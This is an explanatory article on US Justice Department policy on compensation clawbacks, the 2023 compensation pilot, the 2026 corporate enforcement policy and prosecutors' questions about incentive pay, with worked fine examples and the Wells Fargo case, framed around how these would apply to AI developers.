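# Compensation clawbacks and incentive design in Justice Department corporate resolutions, and their application to AI developers

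## Why prosecutors look at how a company pays its people

When a company settles a criminal case with the US Department of Justice, prosecutors may ask how it pays its people, require it to make bonuses depend partly on lawful conduct, and reduce its fine by the pay it withholds or takes back from wrongdoers. The Department wrote its first general policy on pay in September 2022. Its Criminal Division, which prosecutes foreign bribery, major fraud and money laundering, followed in March 2023 with a three-year trial program, the compensation pilot. Both applied to companies in any industry. No AI developer has publicly settled a criminal case on these terms, so how they would work at a company whose staff hold much of their pay in shares has to be inferred from the policies and from cases in other industries.

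### How a company becomes liable for its employees' crimes

A corporation can act only through people, and federal law holds it responsible for the crimes they commit on its behalf under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). The test appears in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the chapter of its internal manual that governs corporate cases. The government must prove that a director, officer, employee or agent broke the law while acting within the scope of their duties and intending, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company need not have gained anything, and under federal law the offender need not be senior. Many state codes, however, can require misconduct by senior management, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress.

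The old common law held that a corporation could not commit treason or felony, though its members could. Courts first accepted that a corporation could be guilty of neglecting a legal duty, and later that it could be guilty of performing one badly. Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to attribute the knowledge and purposes of a corporation's agents to the corporation itself, reasoning that many offenses would otherwise go unpunished. Most federal criminal statutes now cover corporations without naming them, because Congress's general definition of "person" includes companies.

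A company can be criminally liable for an employee's conduct even when the employee had a selfish motive. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that a subsidiary's employee had acted out of personal ambition. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding trouble with its regulator, so he was also acting to benefit the company. The same reasoning would apply to a salesperson who bribes an official to earn a bonus. If the bonus rises with the company's sales, the salesperson has a reason to want the company to gain, and that intent makes the company liable.

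Courts have convicted companies even when the employees who committed the crime were disobeying express instructions. In a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels, the court held that general instructions could not clear a company that made no serious effort to enforce them. A company's compliance program (its rules, training, reporting lines and discipline) therefore matters mainly earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and on what terms. The Department of Justice gives them eleven factors to weigh, and pay bears on several. They consider how good the compliance program was, including the incentives in the company's pay plans, and what the company did after the crime, including whether it used financial penalties against wrongdoers. They also consider whether a prosecution would do disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders and employees who had no part in the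 crime.

### The forms a corporate resolution takes

Few corporate cases go to trial. Prosecutors can decline to bring a case at all, which the Department calls a declination. If they want more than that, they and the company normally negotiate a corporate resolution, which takes one of three forms:

- **Non-prosecution agreement.** The Department files no charges as long as the company keeps its commitments.
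- **Deferred prosecution agreement.** The Department files charges in court but puts the case on hold for a fixed term, often three years, and drops the charges at the end if the company has complied.
- **Guilty plea.** The company admits the offense and receives a conviction.

The Department of Justice describes the two kinds of agreement as a middle ground. Declining a case may let a corporate criminal escape consequences, while a conviction may cost blameless people their jobs or savings and lead agencies to bar the company from government contracts. An agreement lets prosecutors impose conditions while keeping the option to prosecute.

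A company that breaches its agreement can still be prosecuted. In a March 2023 speech to white-collar lawyers, Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, described what happened to Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company (*Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite, Jr. Delivers Keynote*). Ericsson had signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2019 and then failed to hand over documents and information on time. It agreed to plead guilty to the two original charges and to pay a further $200 million. The term of an agreement also gives prosecutors time to check whether a company has actually changed its bonus system.

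### How prosecutors arrive at a fine

A court cannot jail a corporation, but it can fine the company, put it on probation, order it to compensate victims and confiscate its property. To set the fine, the court starts with a calculation in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which prosecutors also use when they negotiate agreements.

The base fine is normally the largest of three figures: the amount a table gives for the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the offense, and the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. A culpability score then measures the company's blame. The score starts at 5, rises if the organization is large and senior people took part in the offense, and falls if the company cooperated and accepted responsibility. Multiplying the base fine by the minimum and maximum multipliers for that score gives the fine range.

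Suppose the base fine is $100 million. The company has more than 1,000 employees and its senior managers took part, which adds 4 points to the starting score of 5. It cooperated and accepted responsibility, which removes 2. The resulting score of 7 carries multipliers of 1.4 and 2.8, so the fine range is $140 million to $280 million.

Prosecutors then take a percentage off for cooperation and remediation, meaning the steps a company takes to discipline wrongdoers and repair its controls. A 40 percent discount from the bottom of the range would reduce the fine in this example to $84 million. That discount is realistic, since according to the Department of Justice's *Report on the Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks*, the software company SAP received a 40 percent reduction and the chemicals company Albemarle received 45 percent off the bottom of its range. Under the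 policy that Polite announced in January 2023, a company that reported itself could receive up to 75 percent off. Cooperation counts twice, once in the culpability score and again in the discount. The fine credit for withheld or recovered pay reduces the fine further.

### Clawback, withholding, deferred pay and vesting

A hypothetical sales manager earns a $100,000 bonus for 2024. Her company pays $60,000 of it in cash in March 2025 and holds back the other $40,000 until March 2028. The $40,000 is deferred pay, meaning the company has awarded it but will deliver it later. Until then, the company can reduce the amount if misconduct comes to light. In January 2024 the company also awarded her 4,000 shares, 1,000 of which vest each January from 2025 to 2028. Shares vest when her right to them becomes unconditional.

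In June 2026 the company discovers that she bribed a customer's official in 2024. Its shares are worth $20 each.

| Part of her pay | Value | Position in June 2026 | What the company can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | $60,000 | Received in March 2025 | Clawback |
| Deferred bonus | $40,000 | Due in March 2028 | Withholding |
| 2,000 vested shares | $40,000 | Already hers | Clawback |
| 2,000 unvested shares | $40,000 | Not yet hers | Withholding, by cancelling the award |

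A clawback recovers pay that the employee has already received, while withholding means cancelling or refusing to pay compensation she has not yet received. Here the company can withhold $80,000 but would have to pursue her for the other $100,000. Whether it may do either depends on her contract and on employment law. Experts told the Department of Justice that withholding future pay is less complex than recovering past pay, and companies reported that a clawback that ends in litigation can cost more than it recovers.

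"Clawback" also has a meaning in US securities law, and companies often have to plan for both kinds. The Advisors' Blog's *Clawbacks* (2022), written for compensation professionals, advised readers to prepare for the Department's new policy alongside two sets of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recover certain pay from a chief executive or finance chief after misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The Dodd-Frank rules, then pending, make listed companies recover excess bonuses from executives after such a correction, even if nobody did anything wrong. Both are triggered by a correction to the accounts, whereas the Justice Department's approach starts from criminal misconduct and can reach employees at any level.

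### The two reasons for looking at pay

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official, set out both reasons in her 15 September 2022 memorandum to prosecutors, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*.

The first reason is that pay affects conduct. Monaco reasoned that employees who stand to lose money for misconduct are more likely to obey the law and avoid its gray areas, and that more employees will promote compliance if the company rewards them for it. In a speech at New York University the same day, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, she added that nobody should have a financial interest in ignoring warning signs. That extends the argument beyond the person who pays a bribe to the manager whose bonus depends on the resulting sale.

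Misconduct often comes to light years after the company has paid the bonus that encouraged it. The memorandum therefore tells prosecutors to check whether a company can impose a penalty after the fact, through clawbacks or by placing part of an employee's pay in escrow, where a third party holds it for a time. Monaco presented the link between pay and conduct as a premise, and the memorandum's section on pay cites no studies to support it.

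The second reason is that a company's shareholders bear the cost of its fine, and many of them knew nothing of the crime. The manager in the example could keep her $180,000 while the shareholders paid the $84 million. Monaco wanted to shift part of the burden onto the people responsible. If the company recovers her pay and its fine falls by the same amount, she is worse off and the shareholders are better off.

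This second argument has limits. In its own principles for prosecutors, the Department of Justice acknowledges that punishing shareholders may be much less unfair when they profited substantially from widespread crime, even if they did not know about it. Another limit is the amount of money recovered. The sales manager's entire bonus and shares together come to about a fifth of one percent of the $84 million fine. Recovering pay from one middle manager affects her greatly but does very little for shareholders. The sums become significant for them only when many employees, or very highly paid ones, lose pay.

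In *Crime and the Corporation*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2022) found that corporate fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's share price, though he partly agreed with opponents' long-standing complaint that corporate criminal liability "punishes the innocent". Shareholders may still lose money, since investors may have expected the fine and marked the shares down earlier. But if fines do cost shareholders little, there is less unfairness for a clawback to correct. The case for clawbacks would then depend more on the first reason, because a fine that owners barely notice gives them little cause to press managers to behave differently. Coffee thought corporate liability could deter misconduct but largely fails to, because the system offers companies more rewards than punishments. A further fine reduction for companies that recover pay is open to the same criticism, unless the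 loss to individual employees deters them more than the lower fine emboldens the company.

### From the 2022 memorandum to the 2023 pilot

Monaco's memorandum grew out of a review she began in October 2021, when she set up a group of Department officials to rethink corporate enforcement. It was the first Department-wide policy on evaluating pay plans. Prosecutors were to ask whether a company could penalize misconduct and reward compliance, and also what it had done in practice. A company with a clawback clause in its contracts would have to show that it had tried, as far as possible, to use it after discovering wrongdoing. Prosecutors were also to ask whether the company had used non-disclosure or non-disparagement terms in pay or severance agreements to stop people from revealing crimes.

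The memorandum covered current and former employees, executives and directors whose "direct or supervisory actions or omissions" contributed to a crime. That wording could include a manager who was merely careless. The pilot later covered supervisors only if they knew of the crime or were willfully blind to it.

Monaco asked the Criminal Division to work out by the end of 2022 how to reward companies that adopt clawback policies and use them. A working group in the Division consulted company lawyers, compliance experts and federal regulators, who advised it to combine rewards with penalties, let companies design their own schemes, and treat money as only one part of a compliance culture. International companies warned that some countries protect employees' pay so strongly that recovering it is difficult even after a conviction.

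Prosecutors were already applying parts of the idea. In December 2022 the Criminal Division declined to prosecute the French aerospace company Safran, partly because it had withheld deferred pay from a former employee involved in the misconduct. That month Danske, Denmark's largest bank, agreed as part of a guilty plea to add compliance criteria to its bonus system. Monaco said in her 2 March 2023 speech announcing the pilot, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at American Bar Association*, that Danske executives who fail on compliance now lose their bonuses.

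The Criminal Division published the terms the next day in the Department of Justice's *The Criminal Division’s Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (2023), and the program took effect on 15 March 2023. It required every company that entered a corporate resolution with the Division to include compliance criteria, which are conditions tied to lawful and ethical conduct, in its pay and bonus system. It also offered companies a credit against their fines if they withheld or recovered pay from wrongdoers and from people with authority over the wrongdoers or their business area who knew of the misconduct or were willfully blind to it.

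## Finding which federal policy on pay applies

The compensation pilot's three years ended in mid-March 2026. Under the Department of Justice memorandum that created the pilot, the Criminal Division was then to decide whether to extend or modify it. As of early December 2026, there is no known public announcement of an extension, a change or an end. A company that settles now therefore cannot assume that prosecutors will reduce its fine by the pay it withholds or recovers.

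The memorandum's wording suggests that the program ended when its three years were up. It has no clause that keeps the program running until the Division decides, and no transitional rule for open cases. The Division had to require compliance criteria in every resolution it entered into "during the Program", so coverage depends on the date of the settlement rather than the date of the crime. On this reading, the program would not cover the company in the earlier example, which discovered its sales manager's bribe in June 2026 and would negotiate entirely after the three years. Nor would it cover a company that sued a manager for her bonus in 2025, expecting a credit, but had not settled with the Division by March 2026.

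The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because the Division can also instruct its prosecutors directly. Nicole Argentieri, who then led the Division, described one such instruction in a November 2024 Department of Justice post, *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement*. Prosecutors were to tell companies early in an investigation that the Division could reward them for withholding or recovering pay.

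Companies could not enforce the pilot in court even while it ran, because a footnote to the memorandum describes it as internal guidance that gives nobody legal rights. The fine credit always depended on prosecutors following their own policy, and a company that wants the credit now needs prosecutors to agree to it in the settlement.

### Whether the March 2026 enforcement policy replaced the pilot

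On 10 March 2026, five days before the pilot's third anniversary, the Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy (CEP) for criminal cases in all its offices, except antitrust cases. The policy sets out when a company that reports itself, cooperates and repairs its controls can avoid prosecution or receive a reduced penalty. The law firm WilmerHale found in *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) that the policy repeats almost word for word the version the Criminal Division published for its own cases in May 2025.

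WilmerHale noted that the Department's press release gave the new policy a broader scope than the policy's own text does. According to the release, the policy replaces the "corporate enforcement policies" of individual components (parts of the Department such as the Criminal Division) and of the U.S. Attorneys' Offices, the Department's 93 regional prosecuting offices. Cleary Gottlieb, in *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), read the policy itself as replacing everything that components and regional offices had issued before. If the pay pilot was among the replaced policies, it ended on 10 March.

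There is a good argument that replacing the enforcement policy did not affect the credit for recovered pay. The Division wrote in 2023 that the pay pilot did not modify its enforcement policy, and it offered the fine credit on top of any other reduction. Argentieri still treated the two as separate policies in 2024. The version of the enforcement policy from that month, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, contains no credit for recovered pay. When the Division started a pilot to reward whistleblowers in August 2024, it temporarily amended the enforcement policy, but it never did so for the pay pilot.

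Two other law firms' accounts fit this narrower reading. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes the replaced policies as self-disclosure frameworks, which parts of the Department had adopted since 2022 on Monaco's instructions. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* includes the Criminal Division's May 2025 policy among those replaced. The pay pilot also came from Monaco's instructions, but companies did not have to report themselves to benefit, and SAP received the fine credit without doing so.

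However, the press release refers to "corporate enforcement policies", a broader category than self-disclosure. The pilot easily fits that description because it governed what the Division demanded from companies and how much it fined them.

Both sides can find support on the Division's website. One page, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*, lists the pilot beside the Department-wide policy of 10 March 2026. That could mean the Division thought the new policy had left the pilot in place. But the page is undated, so the Division may have added the new policy before the pilot's three years ended. The page also presents the list as information on "our corporate enforcement policies and prosecutions", which is almost exactly the category in the press release. The list includes a 2023 speech and the temporary amendment to the superseded policy, so being listed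 is little evidence that a document is in force.

The whistleblower rule is better evidence that the 2026 policy leaves out the credit for recovered pay. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes how the policy keeps an exception that began in a pilot, for companies that report misconduct within 120 days of an internal whistleblower complaint. Paul Weiss compared the 2025 and 2026 versions in detail and mentioned no credit for recovered pay. The Division has made a pilot permanent before, when its 2016 pilot on foreign bribery grew into the enforcement policy that it applied to all its corporate cases from 2018, but there is no known equivalent for the pay pilot.

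The credit survives only if the March policy did not replace the pilot and the Division then chose to continue it. The first condition is plausible, but there is no public evidence for the second. It is safer to assume that the credit is no longer a rule and that prosecutors may, at most, still choose to offer it.

### What agreements signed since March can show

The pilot required a pay clause in every corporate resolution with the Criminal Division, so checking later agreements for that clause is a practical test of which policy applies. Two agreements are obvious candidates to check. In July 2026 an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance program in a foreign-bribery case, as Appel (2026) reported in *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*. EagleBank and its parent company agreed to pay more than $9.7 million under a non-prosecution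 agreement, according to Law360's *EagleBank To Pay $9.7M In Latest DOJ Nonprosecution Deal*. They admitted willfully failing to implement an anti-money-laundering program and allowing a friend of the bank's former chief executive to run a fraudulent check scheme.

Whether either agreement contains the pay clause is unconfirmed. The clause would be in the attachment that lists the company's compliance commitments. The bribery agreement is the better test, because foreign bribery is core Criminal Division work and the pilot bound only that Division. If the clause is there, prosecutors were still requiring compliance criteria in July, although they may have reused a standard attachment. If it is missing, the requirement probably ended with the pilot.

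Neither result would settle the status of the fine credit. A reader would have to look for the credit in the calculation of the fine, and its absence could just mean that the company had recovered no pay. Argentieri counted 16 companies that had agreed to compliance criteria by November 2024, and only three had received a fine reduction.

One case under the new policy does concern pay. The Department declined to prosecute Campus Eye, a company involved in a fraud that affected insurers' payouts. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses First DOJ Fraud Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* lists changes to the company's billing, payment and compensation policies among its remedial steps. Pay policies were part of the remediation even though the fine credit could not apply, since a declination leaves no criminal fine to reduce. However, this is only one case, and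 changing a pay policy is different from taking money back from wrongdoers.

### How pay still counts without the fine credit

Disciplining employees is the most secure route. To earn a declination under the 2026 policy, a company must have voluntarily reported its misconduct, fully cooperated, and remediated in a timely and appropriate way, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. Paul Weiss found that the remediation standards, which include disciplining employees, are unchanged from 2025.

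The 2024 version called for disciplining people who took part in the misconduct, people who failed in oversight, and those with supervisory authority over the area where the crime occurred. That group is wider than the pilot's culpable supervisors because it can include managers who were only careless. But the discipline did not have to be financial. A company could presumably dismiss or demote a manager and leave her past bonuses alone, whereas the pilot rewarded companies specifically for withholding or recovering pay.

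Discipline can still be worth more to a company than the pilot's credit was. Some companies report themselves in good faith but do not qualify for a declination, because the report did not meet the policy's definition or because of aggravating factors. The 2026 policy normally offers them a non-prosecution agreement and a discount of 50 to 75 percent from the bottom of the fine range. If the range starts at $140 million, the company pays between $35 million and $70 million, and each percentage point of the discount is worth $1.4 million. Recovering all $180,000 from the sales manager would have earned an equal credit under the pilot, about an eighth of the value of one percentage point. Prosecutors weigh cooperation and remediation together, so a company cannot know how much its treatment of one manager affected the discount.

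The May 2025 policy gave these companies a fixed 75 percent discount. Under the new range, prosecutors can give a smaller discount to a company that cooperated or remediated less well, so its handling of wrongdoers' pay can matter more. Prosecutors must also explain in the agreement the reasons for the company's cooperation credit. Some of those explanations may mention pay if prosecutors give it weight.

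Prosecutors can also ask for compliance criteria without the pilot, as they did before it existed. Argentieri cited earlier resolutions with Danske and the payments companies MoneyGram and Western Union. For companies that qualify for neither a declination nor the standard non-prosecution agreement, the 2026 policy lets prosecutors decide on the appropriate resolution. The evaluation guidance (ECCP) lists questions for prosecutors to ask about pay. In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence".

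The end of the pilot does not by itself release a company from an agreement signed during it. A company that promised to add compliance criteria and report on them every year made that promise for the term of its agreement. The same applies to the Department's promises. TD Bank, for example, received a reduction of about $2 million when it pleaded guilty and could receive up to $5.5 million more if it recovers further pay during the term of its plea agreement.

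Many of these agreements will run for some time. Sean Tonolli, a lawyer at the firm Cahill, counted 15 corporate enforcement actions in 2025 by the Fraud Section, which handled most of the Criminal Division's corporate cases. Three were indictments and at least one was a declination. The pilot was still within its three years, so its terms required a pay clause in all the others. A company that signed a three-year agreement in late 2025 would report on its bonus criteria until late 2028.

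### Which office would handle the case

The pilot applied only to cases handled by the Criminal Division, and the Department has since moved part of that Division's work to a new National Fraud Enforcement Division. In April 2026, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, ordered the Department to create the new division and transfer more than 150 Criminal Division prosecutors to it. A rule defining the new division's powers took effect on 24 August, according to Gibson Dunn's *The National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026). The division's main task is to prosecute fraud against taxpayers and taxpayer-funded programs.

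The Criminal Division and the Fraud Division can both prosecute most kinds of fraud, but only the Fraud Division can prosecute tax crimes and fraud on health plans. The Fraud Division can also prosecute any other federal crime it finds during an investigation within its remit, and the attorney general can assign it any case. The Criminal Division renamed its Fraud Section the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section and kept its foreign-bribery unit intact. In *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Enforcement Priorities*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected that section to concentrate on areas such as securities fraud and insider trading.

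| Type of case | Likely office | Position on pay in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign bribery | Criminal Division | Enforcement policy applies; fine credit uncertain |
| Securities fraud, insider trading | Criminal Division | Enforcement policy applies; fine credit uncertain |
| Fraud on government contracts or programs | Fraud Division, though the Criminal Division also has authority | Enforcement policy applies; the pilot is relevant only if the Criminal Division takes the case |
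| Tax crime, fraud on health plans | Fraud Division | Enforcement policy applies; the pilot does not cover this office |
| Antitrust crime | Antitrust Division | Separate program, outside the enforcement policy and the pilot |

An AI developer accused of misleading its investors would therefore probably deal with the Criminal Division, while one accused of overcharging a federal agency would more likely deal with the Fraud Division. A&O Shearman noted that the new division called government procurement fraud a "critical priority" in its August 2026 priorities.

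The Fraud Division set out its approach to companies in a memorandum released on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company must give "great weight" to factors such as whether the case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* adds that prosecutors should follow the Department's broader policies on corporate enforcement. Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that a Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee companies' compliance with their resolutions. This oversight could cover any promises the companies made about bonuses.

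It is unconfirmed whether the memorandum itself deals with pay. Its instruction to follow Department-wide policy covers the enforcement policy, which requires companies to discipline employees, and the general principles for prosecuting companies, under which prosecutors already consider pay. The instruction does not cover the pilot, which was a Criminal Division program. A company that wants a fine credit from the Fraud Division would have to persuade prosecutors to use their discretion to grant one.

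Gibson Dunn warned that when the Criminal Division and the Fraud Division are both interested in the same conduct, a company that settles with one should not assume that the other is bound. If the Criminal Division agreed to reduce a fine by the amount of pay the company recovered, the company would need separate assurance that the Fraud Division would not seek a further penalty for the same conduct.

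## Answering prosecutors' questions about incentives

Even if the fine credit has ended, prosecutors still have a published list of questions about pay. The list is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (ECCP, 2024), the guidance the Criminal Division uses to judge whether a company's compliance program works. The Division added questions about pay structures in March 2023, when it announced the pilot, and last revised the guidance in September 2024. That version still appears on the Division's policy list (U.S. Department of Justice, *Corporate Enforcement*) alongside the March 2026 enforcement policy, and Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* also treats it as current.

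The questions come under the heading "Compensation Structures and Consequence Management". Consequence management means the procedures a company uses to identify, investigate, punish and remedy violations. Prosecutors look at the compliance program as it stood at the time of the offense and again when they decide whether to charge the company, so the company can still fix its bonus plan between the offense and the charging decision.

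Few of the questions name a document, so the company has to work out which records would answer them. Records that existed when the investigation began will usually be more convincing than explanations the company's lawyers write afterwards.

### Who sets pay and who decides on discipline

Prosecutors ask what role compliance staff play in designing and awarding financial incentives for senior people. They want to learn whether anyone outside the sales business could object to a bonus plan before it took effect, or to a bonus before the company paid it.

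The best records of compliance staff's role in setting pay are minutes of the compensation committee (the directors who set executives' pay), drafts of the pay plan with compliance staff's comments, and a list of bonuses that the company reduced after those staff objected. Saying that the compliance officer received a copy of the finished plan is a weak answer. Minutes showing that the officer attended every meeting for three years but never questioned an award are only slightly better.

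Prosecutors also ask who takes part in disciplinary decisions. A head of sales who decides whether to punish the company's best salesperson has a conflict of interest if his bonus depends on her sales, because dismissing her would reduce it. A company can address this conflict by giving the decision to a panel that includes legal and compliance staff, and its files should show that the panel actually decided the cases.

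Under the guidance, prosecutors also compare compliance staff with other departments in pay, rank and access to decision-makers. This comparison matters because a junior compliance officer is unlikely to block an executive's bonus, even if the written procedure allows it.

### Whether employees can meet their targets lawfully

One question is whether the company has evaluated if its commercial targets can be met lawfully and ethically. Jenner & Block's *Key Insights from Updated DOJ Guidance Regarding the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 changes, highlighted this question for clients, so companies have had more than three years to prepare an answer.

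A pay plan can encourage crime in two ways. It can reward misconduct directly, as when a salesperson earns a commission on a contract she won with a bribe. She can still earn money from honest sales, but she earns more by bribing. A plan can also make lawful work unprofitable, as when an employee receives nothing unless she meets a quota that nobody can meet honestly.

Suppose a bank employee can honestly open 40 accounts a month. Under one plan she earns $25 for every account. Under another she earns $1,000 if she opens at least 60 accounts and nothing if she opens fewer, and the bank dismisses people who keep missing the quota.

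| Her conduct that month | $25 per account | $1,000 for reaching 60 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 40 accounts honestly | $1,000 | $0, and she risks dismissal |
| Adds 20 fake accounts and is not caught | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Adds 20 fake accounts, and the bank takes back the whole bonus | $0 | $0 |

A clawback works much better under the commission plan than under the quota. An employee on commission who cheats and loses her bonus ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had been honest. Under the quota, she ends up with $0, the same as if she had been honest. The bank may also dismiss her for cheating, but it might have dismissed her for missing the quota anyway. The risk of prosecution may still deter her, but the pay plan gives her no reason to be honest, so the bank has to lower the quota.

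Companies can change plans of the first kind too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement Note*, the 2024 midterm report on the pilot, describes a company that, before settling its case, voluntarily removed measures of contracts won from its commercial team's bonuses.

To show that its targets are achievable, a company needs to know how it chose them. Useful records include the market estimates behind each target, the share of employees who met it, complaints that it was too high, and the reasons employees gave for leaving. Saying that most employees met their targets is a weak answer, because they may have done so by cheating.

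A better test is to recalculate the results using only sales that pass a check. If 80 of 100 employees reported reaching the quota, but only 12 did so once the bank excluded accounts that customers never used, meeting the quota probably depended on bad sales. Some customers open accounts and forget about them, so the bank would still need to contact a sample of the customers with unused accounts.

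Prosecutors also ask whether the company has considered how its "other incentives" affect compliance. Promotions, public rankings and the threat of dismissal can all push people toward a target. Removing a quota from the bonus plan achieves little if managers still use it to decide whom to dismiss.

### How Wells Fargo's sales goals led to fake accounts

On 21 February 2020, Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, settled a case about cross-selling, which means selling additional products to existing customers. The bank admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressured employees to meet "unrealistic sales goals" (Insurance Journal, 2020).

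Thousands of Wells Fargo employees provided millions of accounts or products to customers under false pretenses or without their consent. To meet sales goals, they falsified records, forged signatures and misused customers' personal information, according to Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* (2020). The law firm Constantine Cannon (2020) noted that the bank admitted collecting millions of dollars in fees and interest it was not entitled to and harming customers' credit ratings.

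The bank agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve three matters, according to Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*. In the criminal case, Wells Fargo signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft. It also settled the Justice Department's civil claims under a 1989 law on financial institutions and settled with the SEC. The SEC was to receive $500 million for investors who had lost money, leaving $2.5 billion for the two Justice Department matters.

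In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the settlement, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil*, prosecutors traced all three matters to a years-long practice of pressuring employees to meet unrealistic goals, and described the employees' misconduct as the result of that pressure. A bank could more easily have presented itself as the victim of dishonest employees if its staff had cheated only to earn extra commission.

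The description fits a quota that makes honest work unprofitable. But "pressure" can include a manager's daily demands and the fear of losing a job as well as the hope of a bonus, so the settlement does not show how much of the misconduct a different bonus plan would have prevented.

The case predates the current questions on pay by three years, but it shows what a very bad set of answers would look like. The bank admitted that employees could not meet the targets honestly. Its leaders also knew early on about the misconduct, including violations of federal criminal law, as Nation Thailand reported, yet the pressure continued until 2016. Wells Fargo therefore could not say that it had missed the problem, as a company that never examined its targets could.

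The bank's board took back pay from executives over the scandal, but the total is unconfirmed. The bank could not have received the pilot's fine credit for doing so, because the credit did not exist until 2023. Prosecutors using today's guidance would ask what percentage of those executives' pay the board had cancelled or recovered, because even a large sum can be a small part of what an executive earned over 14 years.

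### What pay the company can still reach

Prosecutors ask whether the company can cancel or recover bonuses and deferred pay if misconduct comes to light before or after the award. They also ask what percentage of executives' pay is structured to encourage "enduring ethical business objectives". The guidance does not define that phrase or set a minimum percentage. A company could reasonably begin its answer with the share of pay it holds back and can cancel for misconduct.

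In the earlier example, the company could still withhold $80,000 of the sales manager's $180,000 in bonus and shares, or 44 percent. That figure is right only if her contract lets the company cancel the pay for misconduct. Many companies defer pay mainly to keep people from leaving, and require only that the employee still work there on the payment date. If that is the only condition on the manager's $40,000 deferred bonus, the company may owe it to her in 2028 unless it dismisses her first.

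A company can answer these questions with its bonus plan, individual award agreements and vesting schedule. The award agreements matter most, because a policy on the company's website may not bind an employee who never agreed to it.

Prosecutors also ask about pay that an executive or employee would not have earned without misconduct attributable to them "directly or indirectly". Suppose the manager's bribe won a sale that added $30,000 to her supervisor's bonus, and he had ignored warnings about that customer. A policy that covers only the person who paid the bribe would let him keep the $30,000. The guidance does not explain how far "indirectly" extends, but it seems fair to apply it to a supervisor who ignored warnings and not to one who supervised carefully and was deceived.

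A listed company might answer by producing the clawback policy that the SEC's rules require. That policy alone is a weak answer, because an accounting restatement triggers those rules, and a sales manager's bribe may never lead to one.

Prosecutors also want to know how employees learn that they cannot keep the proceeds of misconduct. Signed award agreements and training records can show this. If employees first hear of the clawback policy when the company demands money back, the policy cannot have deterred them.

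### How much pay the company has taken back

Prosecutors learn little from a clawback policy that the company has never used. They ask for specific examples of promotions or awards the company denied, deferred pay it cancelled and money it recovered. They also ask whether the company made a good-faith effort to follow its policy in response to the misconduct under investigation. Committee decisions, payroll records, repayment demands and court filings can serve as evidence. SAP, for instance, withheld pay from culpable employees and then defended its decision in litigation.

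A company may have a good reason for recovering no compensation, and prosecutors are to take account of local law and circumstances. The company should be able to produce the legal advice it received and explain what other penalties it used. A claim that a lawsuit would have been awkward or expensive is much less convincing if nobody worked out the cost at the time.

Prosecutors also ask how much pay has actually gone up or down because of compliance. A table by rank and year is the clearest way to present the reductions. This one is for a hypothetical company and covers only employees whom it found to have committed misconduct:

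| Year | Rank | People | Their bonuses and share awards | Cancelled or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Executives | 2 | $3,000,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2024 | Managers | 5 | $600,000 | $90,000 | 15% |
| 2024 | Other staff | 40 | $400,000 | $280,000 | 70% |
| 2025 | Executives | 1 | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | 10% |
| 2025 | Managers | 4 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| 2025 | Other staff | 30 | $300,000 | $225,000 | 75% |

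The company could truthfully tell prosecutors that it took back $845,000 in two years. But executives lost only about 3 percent of their bonuses and share awards, while ordinary staff lost 72 percent. The executives may have committed less serious violations, or their contracts may have lacked a clawback clause. Prosecutors would expect the company to explain the difference and, if the clause was missing, why it required one only from ordinary staff.

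A company that gives people bonuses or promotions for good compliance work should list them in a second table, with the amounts. If the company says that compliance counts in every performance review but cannot find anyone whose pay changed as a result, the criterion probably has no effect.

### Whether senior people face the same consequences

Prosecutors ask whether the company disciplines people fairly and consistently across ranks, countries and business units. They also ask about similar cases that ended differently, and whether compliance staff monitor the results. To answer, the company needs a log of every case that records the employee's rank, the violation, the penalty, who decided it and how long the investigation took.

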